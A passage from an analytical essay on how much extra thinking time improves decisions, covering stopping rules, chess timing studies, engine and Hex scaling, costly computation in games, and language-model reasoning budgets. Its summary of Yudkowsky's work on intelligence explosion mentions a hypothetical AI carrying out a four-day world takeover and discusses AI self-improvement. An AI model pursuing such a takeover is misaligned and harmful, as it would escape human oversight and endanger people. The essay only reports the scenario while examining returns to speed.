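| Shortfall halves when thinking time quadruples | 10,000 hours (14 months) | 36 seconds |
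| Every doubling of time adds the same amount | 1 million hours (114 years) | 1 hour |
| The whole value arrives after one hour | 1 hour | 0.0036 seconds |

Several of these curves can look similar over the first hour, so a mind can't find its best stopping time at high speed just by extrapolating from what it learned at low speed. It can check whether its answers are still improving, but this can't reveal a threshold in advance, because the answers don't improve until the end.

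### Problems of unknown difficulty

A mind often doesn't know where the threshold is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers problems that take an unknown amount of resources to solve and are solved completely once that amount is spent. Suppose a problem will take between one subjective year and a million, and the time required is equally likely to fall within each doubling in this range. There are about twenty doublings, so each one adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of having solved the problem. The expected gain is therefore logarithmic in thinking time, even though the problem has a threshold. In one calendar year, a human-speed thinker would only reach the bottom of the range, while a mind a million times as fast would reach the top.

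Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* considers a whole research field, which has many separate problems to solve. The logarithmic pattern is only an approximation, and the Global Priorities Project describes a case where it fails. If a task includes 1,000 units of predictable work plus a part of unknown difficulty, fewer than 1,000 units cannot complete it, and the chance of success may rise steeply just above 1,000.

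The mind may also be looking for something that doesn't exist. Halac, Kartik and Liu, in *Contests for Experimentation*, analyse the search for an innovation that may be impossible. Suppose that if the idea exists, the mind has a constant chance λ of finding it in each short unit of subjective time, and that the idea is worth v. Each failure makes it less likely that the idea exists. If p is the current probability that it does, the mind should give up when pλv, the expected gain from another unit of searching, falls to the price of that unit. This happens when:

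p = c/(λvs)

Each unit of failed search multiplies the odds that the idea exists by e<sup>−λ</sup>. Because the odds shrink exponentially, a million-fold speed-up adds only about 13.8/λ units to the search.

For example, suppose there is an even chance that an idea exists. If it does, finding it takes ten subjective years on average, and it loses 2% of its value with each calendar year of delay. A human-speed thinker should give up after 13.9 years, when the chance that the idea exists has fallen to 20%. A mind a million times as fast should give up after 154 subjective years, which take 81 minutes of calendar time, when that chance has fallen to one in five million. The speed-up raises the probability of success from 37.5% to just under the limit of 50%, the initial chance that the idea exists.

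This result assumes that the mind knows how hard the idea would be to find. If it doesn't, a long failed search is weaker evidence that the idea doesn't exist, because the idea may be harder to find than expected. If λ follows an exponential distribution, for instance, the chance of missing an idea that exists falls roughly as 1/t, and the best search time grows roughly as the square root of speed.

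### The two-option example on a faster machine

The two-option example combines a definite ceiling with slow returns. Suppose the reasoner has to decide beforehand how many simulations to run. Even-numbered simulations add nothing, so it should choose an odd number n. Its expected gain before costs then falls short of the 0.125 ceiling by 1/(8(n + 2)). Adding the cost of the simulations, cn, and minimising the total gives:

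n ≈ √(1/(8c)) − 2

If each simulation subtracts 0.001 from the reasoner's utility, the formula gives 9.2, and the best number of simulations is 9. The gain is 0.114 before the deduction and 0.105 after it. If the deduction per simulation is a million times smaller, the best number is about 11,000 and the net gain is 0.12498. The reasoner runs more than a thousand times as many simulations, and its net gain rises by about a fifth. Nearly half of that increase comes from the smaller deduction for the first nine simulations.

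Hay and colleagues proved an upper limit on the expected number of computations, which would allow the faster reasoner 125 million simulations. That limit grows in proportion to speed, so it greatly overstates how many simulations a fast reasoner should run.

A reasoner that can check the results as it goes needs even fewer simulations. If the true frequency differs from 0.5 by d, it takes roughly 1/d² simulations to tell which option is better, and choosing the wrong one loses d. Finding out which is better is therefore worthwhile only if c/d² is less than d, so d must be larger than about the cube root of c. When c falls by a factor of a million, the smallest difference worth resolving becomes a hundred times smaller. The closest cases need ten thousand times as many simulations but are a hundred times rarer, so on average the reasoner should run only about a hundred times as many simulations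 as before.

### Costs that speed does not remove

So far the only cost of thinking has been the clock time it takes. Speed reduces this cost, whether it comes from a patient getting worse or from a buyer going elsewhere. But thinking also uses energy and hardware, and a faster mind uses more of both in each hour. If these cost e per unit of subjective time, the price of thought becomes:

c/s + e

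This price can't fall below e, however fast the mind is. Suppose energy and hardware cost a thousandth as much as delay at human speed. A million-fold speed-up then lowers the total price only a thousandfold. The best thinking time rises by 6.9/k instead of 13.8/k for the exponential curve, grows about 32-fold instead of a thousandfold when the shortfall is A/t, and grows a thousandfold instead of a million-fold when gains are logarithmic. If running faster also takes more energy per step, e rises with speed and the mind should think for less time than these figures imply.

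The traveller with the notebook loses nothing by waiting 36 hours, until Saturday morning, so c is zero until then and only e matters. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Even at that efficiency, 4,100 subjective years of thought would use about 720,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $72,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Thinking about one thing also uses computation that a mind could have used to think about something else. Dean and Boddy's conveyor robot has one processor for all the objects it can see. When returns diminish, its best policy is to work at each moment on the object for which a little more thinking would add the most. Thinking about one object therefore means giving up some improvement on another. This policy assumes that the decisions are independent and that switching between them takes no time or computation. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent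 Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise when a system combines several anytime algorithms.

Suppose a mind has a thousand equally important decisions to make by tomorrow, and each subjective hour spent on a decision halves the gap between its current choice and the best one. At human speed, it has less than a minute and a half for each decision. At a million times that speed, it has 24,000 hours for each, far more than is useful. It would do better to spend 24 hours on each of a million decisions, if it has that many worth making. When a mind has many decisions to make, a speed-up mainly lets it think about more things.

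### Yudkowsky on returns to speed

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asks how much an AI could gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. In a section on speed, Yudkowsky argues that extra people can't fully replace a long period of time, because the discoveries that separate the twenty-first century from the eleventh had to come one after another. Nobody could have invented transistors without first knowing about electricity.

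Yudkowsky calls this property serial causal depth, and computers have a lot of it. If people had talked continuously for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10<sup>14</sup> sequential steps in a day, although each step is much simpler than a remark.

The argument assumes that each discovery makes the next one possible, so the returns to thinking might keep rising in proportion to subjective time. If they do, a mind should never stop thinking if it runs above a certain speed, and otherwise shouldn't think at all. But between the eleventh century and the twenty-first, people also built telescopes and ran experiments, so we can't tell from this history what a thousand years of thought alone would have produced.

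Yudkowsky recognises that thinking speed limits some fields more than others. Mathematics is limited almost entirely by how fast mathematicians think, while high-energy physics has to wait for particle accelerators. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He suspects that thinking limits most research, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, researchers would keep them running, as they do with accelerators and large telescopes.

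Closed laboratories are good evidence about the effect of a small speed-up in thinking, but weak evidence about a large one. Suppose thinking takes 90% of a project's time and waiting for instruments takes the other 10%. Doubling the speed of thought shortens the project by 45%. Making thought a million times faster shortens it by about 90%, which makes the research only about ten times faster, because almost all the remaining time is spent waiting for instruments.

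Yudkowsky replies that a rational agent would then put its effort into building better instruments, although those also take time to build. He compares a fast AI to a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would draw every possible inference from the data it already had. Its waits might not look long from outside. In a joking footnote, an AI complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for proteins it had ordered, during a world takeover that took four days of clock time.

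That AI would run nearly two million times as fast as a human, and the value of waiting while it thought would depend on how its returns changed over time. If the shortfall in its plans halved every subjective year, it would have little left to improve after a few decades. If every doubling of thinking time improved its plans by the same amount, the last 10,000 years would be worth only as much as the second year. A civilisation could divide up the work and cover more subjects than a single mind, but without new information there would still be a limit to how good its decisions could be.

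Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be a major continuing factor in AI's self-improvement, and expects better algorithms to matter more. He also describes, as one of several positions in the debate, a pessimistic scenario called the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI that does an amount of work w to improve itself gets a return of only log(w), and reinvesting that return achieves almost nothing. For example, if w is a million, the return is 13.8155 (using the natural logarithm), and after adding that to w, the new return is still 13.8155 to four decimal places.

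With logarithmic returns, a mind can have good reason to think a million times as much, as in the earlier calculation, and still gain only 13.8B. Whether that is a lot depends on B. If each doubling of thinking time raises the chance of success by one percentage point, twenty doublings can raise it from 50% to 70%. If each doubling adds five points, ten are enough to raise it from 50% to 100%.

### Are returns to reasoning logarithmic?

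The EA Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* examines how much a mind can improve its plans by thinking longer without making new observations. It starts from the intuition that a plan made in a second might be weak and that five minutes, a day or a year of thought would each improve it, but that another century would add hardly anything and gathering more data would usually be better. It then gives several models in which returns are logarithmic or worse, and considers when a mind could get better returns.

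In the simplest model, the mind generates n plans at random and can always recognise the best one. Let M(θ) be the average of e<sup>θ × quality</sup> for a single plan, where θ is any positive number. Then:

e<sup>θ × (expected quality of the best plan)</sup> ≤ average of e<sup>θ × (quality of the best plan)</sup> ≤ n × M(θ)

The first step holds because an exponential curve bends upwards, as in Ramsey's argument about free information. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives:

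expected quality of the best plan ≤ (ln n + ln M(θ))/θ

The limit therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of plans. If quality follows a bell curve, it grows even more slowly. The expected best of a million plans is at most 5.3 standard deviations above the average, and for a billion plans the limit is 6.4.

The proof requires M(θ) to be finite, which means that extremely good plans must be very rare. If the chance of a plan being better than x falls only as 1/x², a million times as many plans will typically contain one that is a thousand times better. The post includes this exception, but adds that the mind must also be able to recognise such a plan. That may be difficult, since a plan that looks a thousand times better than the rest may contain a mistake.

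In another model, lines of inquiry vary greatly in promise, and a sensible mind pursues the best ones first. If each line takes equally long and is worth half as much as the one before, the first ten provide 99.9% of the total value. This is the exponential shape, so a million-fold speed-up would justify pursuing only about twenty more lines. By the post's own account, the model largely assumes its conclusion.

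Returns are also logarithmic when a mind searches a tree of possible moves and each extra level of depth is equally valuable. With 30 options at every move, examining a million times as many positions lets the mind look only about four moves further ahead. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a more efficient method, alpha-beta search, halves the exponent in the number of positions to examine. In this example, the mind could then look about eight moves further ahead. Returns are still logarithmic, but each doubling of computation is worth twice as much. Forethought also notes that test scores can't rise above 100%, so an apparently steady logarithmic gain is often the middle of an S-shaped curve.

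The post's example of chaos concerns a different limit, the precision of measurements, which the post acknowledges is not quite the same thing as computation. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, so each further day of forecast requires measurements more precise by some constant factor. But the traveller can't make the readings in the notebook more precise by thinking about them.

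Whether returns are logarithmic also depends on how we measure them, a problem acknowledged in the post itself. Four extra moves of lookahead might turn a lost chess game into a win, or make no difference in a game already won. Utility is the right measure for deciding when to stop, but we can't conclude from any of these models that equal steps in search depth or plan quality are equally useful.

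In these models, the mind also gains little from its earlier attempts. A combination lock shows why this matters. Suppose each dial has ten positions and the lock gives no sign until every dial is right. Each added dial multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so a thief who becomes a million times faster can open a lock with only six more dials in the same time. If each dial instead clicks when it reaches the right position, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each. The same speed-up is then enough for a lock with a million times as many dials.

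Yudkowsky's argument about discoveries that build on each other assumes that a thinker can tell whether each step is right before going on to the next. Most of the models in the EA Forum post assume no feedback on individual steps, so the post makes a good case that blind search has logarithmic returns, but not that reasoning in general does. A mathematician can get this feedback by thought alone, by proving a lemma before going on to the next one. A chemist who has worked out how a reaction ought to go usually has to run it to find out whether that step was right.

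## Chess and other games: measured returns to thinking time

Much like the mathematician, a chess player has all the information needed to find the best move before starting to think. Both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, so a player who misses the best move has computed too little.

Chess also makes thinking unusually easy to measure. A clock records how long each player spent on each move. Chess programs, known as engines, play so much better than people that researchers can use them to grade the moves. The website Lichess publishes the records of millions of games a month.

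### How long people think about a move

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people think longer when extra thinking helps more. They analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million Lichess games played in 2019 under 11 time limits. They left out the openings, which players often know by heart, and the ends of very long games.

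They measured the benefit of thinking with the chess engine Stockfish. For each position, the engine looked one move ahead and picked a move, which represented what a player would choose without calculating. It then searched to depth 15, where it plays better than a grandmaster, and picked again. The benefit is the second move's chance of winning minus the first's, both estimated by the deeper search.

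In one position, a shallow search recommends capturing a pawn with the queen. A deeper search finds that this capture would let White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that a different queen move prevents this, so the benefit of thinking is large. In another position, both searches recommend the same capture with a rook, so the benefit is zero because the extra thinking doesn't change the move.

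Under all 11 time limits, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, or 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, average thinking time rose by 0.67 seconds in 60-second games and by 6.7 seconds in 600-second games, about 1% of the starting time in both cases. The relationship was weak for all players, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, though it was modestly stronger among better players.

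The link between thinking time and the actual benefit of thinking was loose partly because players can't know that benefit in advance. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the value of each move as uncertain before the search. This predicted thinking times better. Players took longer when the expected benefit was high, even if the actual benefit was zero, as when their first idea was the only good move but they had to check the others to find out. The calculation estimated the uncertainty from the results of the deeper search, so it assumes that players can sense how unreliable their first impressions are.

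Players' thinking time rose less than proportionally with the benefit of thinking. The researchers attribute this to the value of time on the clock, which they measured by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Using time on a move reduced a player's chance of winning by leaving less for later moves. This reduction grew faster than the time spent, and it was larger when the clock was already low. If it grows with the square of the time, for instance, four times the benefit justifies only twice the thinking. A rule based on these measurements reproduced the pattern in the players' times, except that it had players speed up steadily as their clocks ran down, whereas real players were slowest in the middle of their time.

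A delay penalty that rises in this way also changes how much more a faster mind should think. Suppose the shortfall in a decision is A/t, where t is the amount of thinking, and the penalty grows with the square of clock time. The best amount of thinking then grows as s<sup>2/3</sup>, where s is the mind's speed, instead of as √s. A million-fold speed-up justifies 10,000 times as much thinking, compared with 1,000 times when every second of delay adds the same penalty.

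### Whether players stop at the right time

Players could spend more time on the moves that merit it and still spend too long on every move. The best time to stop thinking is when one more second would improve the present move exactly as much as it would harm later ones. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested this condition on Lichess games from April 2017, which included about 68 million engine-graded moves.

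Howard used the results of games with similar positions and clocks to estimate how much a player's chance of winning falls when the clock shows one second less. The benefit of thinking longer is harder to estimate, because players spend longer on difficult moves. Howard therefore compared the same player, at the same move number and in a similar position, in games with different time limits. People take longer over a move in a five-minute game than in a three-minute one simply because they have more time, so any improvement in the move can be attributed to the extra time.

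The table shows the change in the chance of winning, in percentage points, between each time limit and the next shorter one. Because returns diminish, these figures overestimate the benefit of a further second.

| Time per player | Benefit of one more second, at most | Cost of one more second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 minute | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 0.11 |
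| 10 minutes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In the two fastest kinds of game, even an overestimate of the benefit is well below the cost, so players were thinking too long. The five-minute result could be due to chance, since Howard made twelve such comparisons. In the longest games, the benefit in the table exceeds the cost, but a second comparison, which underestimates the benefit, showed no clear sign that players stopped thinking too soon.

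Howard assumes that the benefit is half the cost and estimates that players in the 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games took about 40% too long over each move. The same calculation with the figures in the table gives 25% to 35%.

The overthinking came mainly from weaker players and from moves made when time was short. For the weakest players in the fastest games, another second of thought did three to six times as much harm as good. For the best players, Howard couldn't detect any difference between the benefit and the harm.

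In one-minute games, Lichess beeps when a player has ten seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and their average mistake grew by about a third of a pawn. Howard argues that the beep still helped them, because the time they saved was worth more than the better moves they gave up, but can't rule out that some players sped up too much.

Better timing would do little to close the gap between weak and strong players, since even thirty times as much time does not close it. Howard finds that the weakest fifth make larger mistakes in 15-minute games than the strongest fifth make in 30-second games.

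### Why the longest thoughts lead to worse moves

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, examined more than 215,000 moves by professional players and found that the moves they spent longest on were worse. In classical games, where each player has at least two hours, each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance that it was the engine's first choice. In blitz games, which allow three to ten minutes in total, each additional second was associated with a drop of about 1.1 points. But players with more time left on the clock tended to choose better moves, after controlling for the time spent on each move.

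These findings are compatible because players decide for themselves when to stop. The two-option example shows how this works. Under the optimal rule for a cost of 0.01 per simulation, which allows at most five, the reasoner does best when it stops early:

| Simulations before stopping | How often this happens | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 20% | 81% |
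| 5 | 13% | 66% |

Simulation improves the reasoner's choices overall, though these results alone might suggest that it makes them worse. The reasoner is right 83% of the time, compared with 75% for one that always stops after one simulation. It runs a fifth simulation only when the first four are evenly split, which suggests that the two options are close.

Sunde and colleagues explain the chess result the same way. Longer thoughts were still followed by worse moves after they controlled for how many positions an engine had to examine and how far the best move was ahead of the second best. They suggest that a position can be hard for a particular player in ways these measures don't capture. Language models show a similar selection effect when they choose how long to reason.

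In a simple comparison of Howard's data, moves were 0.02 to 0.04 pawns worse for each additional second of thinking. But each additional second that came from a more generous time limit made the move about 0.03 pawns better.

A fair test of thinking time must give the same people different amounts of it. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared the games of 20 grandmasters who had played the same opponents in standard and blitz tournaments in 1998 and 1999. The players had an average of three minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. They lost an average of 0.20 pawns per move through mistakes in the standard games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 did worse in blitz.

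Giving players 24 times as much thinking time roughly halved their errors. If errors shrink as a power of thinking time, halving them fully takes about 30 times as long, a much slower return than the A/t of simple sampling. Two points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but they show that even the best players gain from calculation.

Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment in which Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. The players' final choices were better than the first moves they mentioned. The stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the hard ones, so thinking had more chance to help in the hard positions.

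### What engines gain from more time

Testers can set a chess engine's thinking time directly. They usually measure the effect in Elo rating points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, from October 2021, 11 engines played against copies of themselves that had twice as long per move. The table shows how many rating points five of them gained from each doubling.

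| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws in the last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

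Fruit gained more than 100 points from every doubling of its thinking time, with no clear decline, so its rating rose roughly with the logarithm of that time. The stronger engines gained less than Fruit from the first doubling, and their gains generally shrank with each one after it. Komodo Dragon's shrank by nearly a quarter each time. If that continued, all further doublings together would add only about 80 points. Stockfish 14 gained more from the last doubling than from the one before, probably by chance, because the matches were short.

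*Useful data*, a collection of measurements on Stockfish, shows the same pattern. An older version won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5 against a copy of itself with one-eighth of the thinking time, a gain of about 73 Elo points per doubling. A 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 to Stockfish 15. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) says that doubling an engine's speed used to gain about 70 points and now gains the best engines almost nothing. The post gives no measurements, but the decline it describes is consistent with the earlier tests.

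Most chess experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, a draw is the best result a player can get against an opponent that makes no mistakes, however long the player thinks. This limit is the player's fixed-information ceiling. Two engines that hardly ever make a losing mistake will therefore nearly always draw, and more time can't improve the result much.

Draws can also hide improvement. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 when testers started from openings that favoured one side, but only 72 points stronger from balanced openings. Another measure has the engines play each opening twice, once from each side, and compares how many of these pairs each engine wins. By that measure, the difference was 221 with the unbalanced openings and 205 with the balanced ones, so much of the apparent gap between the two tests came from the way ratings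 treat draws.

Rating points are also a poor measure of utility. A gain of 100 points raises a player's expected score from 50% to 64% against an equal, but only from 91% to 95% against someone 400 points weaker. A player who gains the same number of rating points from every doubling of thinking time may therefore see their results improve less each time.

Better software can replace a lot of thinking time. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play as well in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. The Stockfish project reports that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. That is slightly more than Stockfish 14 gained by going from one second per move to two, although the test conditions differ. Even with all four of its gains added to its rating, Fruit reaches only about 3170 with sixteen seconds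 per move, while Stockfish 14 plays at 3565 with one second.

Part of the improvement comes from choosing which lines to search, the problem that Hay and colleagues studied in Go. From the starting position, Stockfish 17 examines about 630,000 positions to reach depth 20 and 6.3 million to reach depth 30. Ten times the computation therefore takes it ten moves deeper, counting both players' moves, whereas a program that followed every line would get less than one move deeper. Stockfish reaches depth 30 by skipping all but a tiny part of the possible play.

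### Exchanging training for thinking time

An engine also benefits from computation done before the game, when its makers trained its neural network. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Like AlphaZero, the programs learned by playing against themselves, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

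With ten times as much training, the program could play as well with about one-fifteenth of the search during a game, until it was searching only one position per move. Whether this reduces total computation depends on how many decisions the program will make. If it has trained for 1,000 hours and takes 15 minutes over each decision, training it ten times as long would take another 9,000 hours and cut each decision to one minute. The extra training saves computation overall only if the program makes more than about 39,000 decisions.

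Jones also found that a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. A player would have the same chance of winning if each side drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. This resembles the model in which a mind generates many plans at random and keeps the best.

On each board, the programs improved with more computation until they reached perfect play. Perfect play took about seven times as much computation for each cell added to the board's width. At that rate, a million times as much computation would allow perfect play on a board only about seven cells wider.

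### What thinking can win from an opponent

Chess and Hex are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The guaranteed value of such a game is the highest average payoff a player can be sure of, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, when each side has a finite number of strategies, the opponent can prevent the player from averaging more than this value.

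In chess, every position has a guaranteed value of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw or 0 for a loss. A mistake is a move that lowers the guaranteed value for the player who makes it. Since only mistakes change this value:

result = guaranteed value at the start + total of the opponent's mistakes − total of the player's own mistakes

A player can avoid mistakes by thinking, but that secures at most the result that perfect play guarantees. A better result depends on the opponent making mistakes, so an advantage in thinking is worth most against a fallible opponent. Consistent with this, Vidulich and Tsang found that in the grandmasters' standard games that had a winner, winners lost an average of 0.15 pawns per move through mistakes and losers lost 0.39.

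A player can also look for moves that make the opponent more likely to make a mistake. Suppose three moves all lead to a draw with perfect play, but the opponent will make a losing mistake 1% of the time after the first, 10% after the second and 30% after the third. All three guarantee the same result, but the player's expected scores against this opponent are 0.505, 0.55 and 0.65. Calculation can show which positions are complicated, but the player needs evidence about the opponent to know how often they make mistakes in such positions.

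Matching pennies separates these two kinds of knowledge completely. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. By choosing at random, either player can guarantee an average of zero. If the opponent shows heads with probability q, the first player's average winnings are:

- 2q − 1 from showing heads
- 1 − 2q from showing tails

When q is 0.5, both expected payoffs are zero, so no amount of thought can beat, on average, an opponent who chooses at random with equal odds. When q is 0.6, always showing heads wins an average of 0.2 per round, but the first player has to know about the bias, which can't be worked out from the rules of the game.

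Suppose the first player starts with no idea of the bias and follows whichever side has come up more often, choosing at random after a tie. Against the 60% opponent, this strategy wins an average of 0.09 per round after ten observed rounds and 0.19 after a hundred. A mind that ran a million times faster could think for years between rounds but would still have to wait for the same observations. It could do better only if it already had other evidence, such as a record of the opponent's past games or the code of a program it was playing against.

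Exploiting the bias is also risky, because an opponent who notices that a player always shows heads can switch to tails and win every round.

### When thinking is costly to both players

The guaranteed value doesn't account for the computation needed to work out what to do. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass included this in their theory of games with costly computation. Each player chooses a program to play the game, and the payoff depends on both the result and the computation the program uses.

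A game can lose its equilibrium when computation counts against the players' winnings. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing their own. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and in equilibrium both choose at random. Suppose that choosing at random takes slightly more computation than always showing the same side. Against a random opponent, every strategy wins zero on average, so the matching player would do better to avoid the extra computation and always show heads. The opponent would then always show tails, the matching player would switch to tails, and they would never settle. Halpern and Pass make this argument with rock, paper, scissors. It holds however small the extra computation is.

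In games that aren't zero-sum, both players can end up better off if they have points deducted for computation. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The players meet for 50 rounds, and each round counts for 10% less than the one before. With no deduction for computation, both should defect in round 50, because nothing comes after it. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 49 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

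But a player has to keep count to know when the last round has come. Suppose keeping count lowers a player's payoff by 0.05 and both players use tit for tat, a strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who kept count could gain 2 by defecting in round 50, but discounted over that many rounds, the gain is worth only 0.011. So neither player counts, and both cooperate throughout. Each gets a total of about 30, compared with about 10 if both had defected from the start.

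If one player becomes a million times faster and the payoff it loses by counting falls in proportion, that player will count the rounds and defect in the last one. The slower player would still lose more by counting than it could gain, so both players cooperate until then. If both become that fast, both will count and cooperation will unravel. Compared with when both were slow, a player's payoff rises by 0.011 if it alone is fast, but each player's payoff falls by about 20 if both are.

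## Language models: measured returns to longer reasoning

Testers can control how much computation a language model uses on each problem, as they can with a chess engine. Because language models can attempt problems ranging from mathematics to medicine, testers can also measure how the returns to thinking vary across kinds of problems.

A language model writes one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of computation for each, so it does very little computation if it answers a hard question immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it can break the problem into steps, try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A longer chain means more computation before the answer. Researchers call this test-time scaling because the extra computation happens when someone uses the model rather than during training.

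*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes two other ways to use extra computation. The model can produce many complete answers and choose one or combine them. Or it can work on several unfinished chains of reasoning and continue only the promising ones, as a chess program does with lines of play.

### Accuracy against budget

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how the performance of leading models rises with computation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. Each model could keep submitting new answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the new limit.

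| Test | Contents | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
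| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the score. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. These budgets include the tokens a model reads, so a budget of ten million tokens leaves far fewer than ten million for reasoning.

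A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so a model kept credit for a right answer even if it later gave a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

In half the runs, the testers also told the model after each submission whether it was correct, which it could not have learned by thinking longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools and could not look anything up, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

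Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A performance profile therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and the point at which one model stops improving is weak evidence of where a better one would stop.

A model's accuracy can rise steeply with the token limit because the lower limit cut it off before it finished. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested models on four sets of mathematics problems under limits of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, Qwen-3.6-Plus's average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 80.0%, but Gemini-3-Flash's rose only from 90.4% to 91.4%. On the hardest competition problems, Qwen used an average of 15,472 tokens under the lower limit, so it must often have run out before reaching an answer. Gemini used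 about 4,800 tokens per problem under either limit, so the higher limit made little difference. Because models' accuracy curves cross, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) argues that the ranking of models on a test depends on the token budget.

More recent models differ just as much in how many tokens they need. In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000, with both models at their highest effort settings. According to the website Tabbit, which cited the same tester's figures, going from high to maximum effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 2 points, to 53, and its cost per task from $1.72 to $3.26. The setting just below maximum also scored 53 on these tasks, at a lower cost.

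### The claim that models overthink

Two papers from 2026 argue that longer reasoning can make a model's answers worse. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They set budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and at the limit they made it answer. The better of the two models, DeepSeek-R1-32B, had these results:

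| Token budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Zhou, Ling and colleagues also tracked each change of answer. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right. The researchers read 80 of the right-to-wrong changes and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. The best token budget also depended on difficulty. On another set of problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

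These results clearly show diminishing returns, but not that accuracy eventually falls. The drop from 55.8% to 54.9% is about half of one problem out of 60. The counts of changed answers are also inconsistent with the accuracy figures, since they imply a net loss of 55 correct answers from 12,000 tokens onwards, when the model had only about 33. There is somewhat stronger evidence of a decline on a set of 198 science questions, where accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about five questions, between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens. But a model forced to continue after it tries to stop may behave differently from one that continues without being forced.

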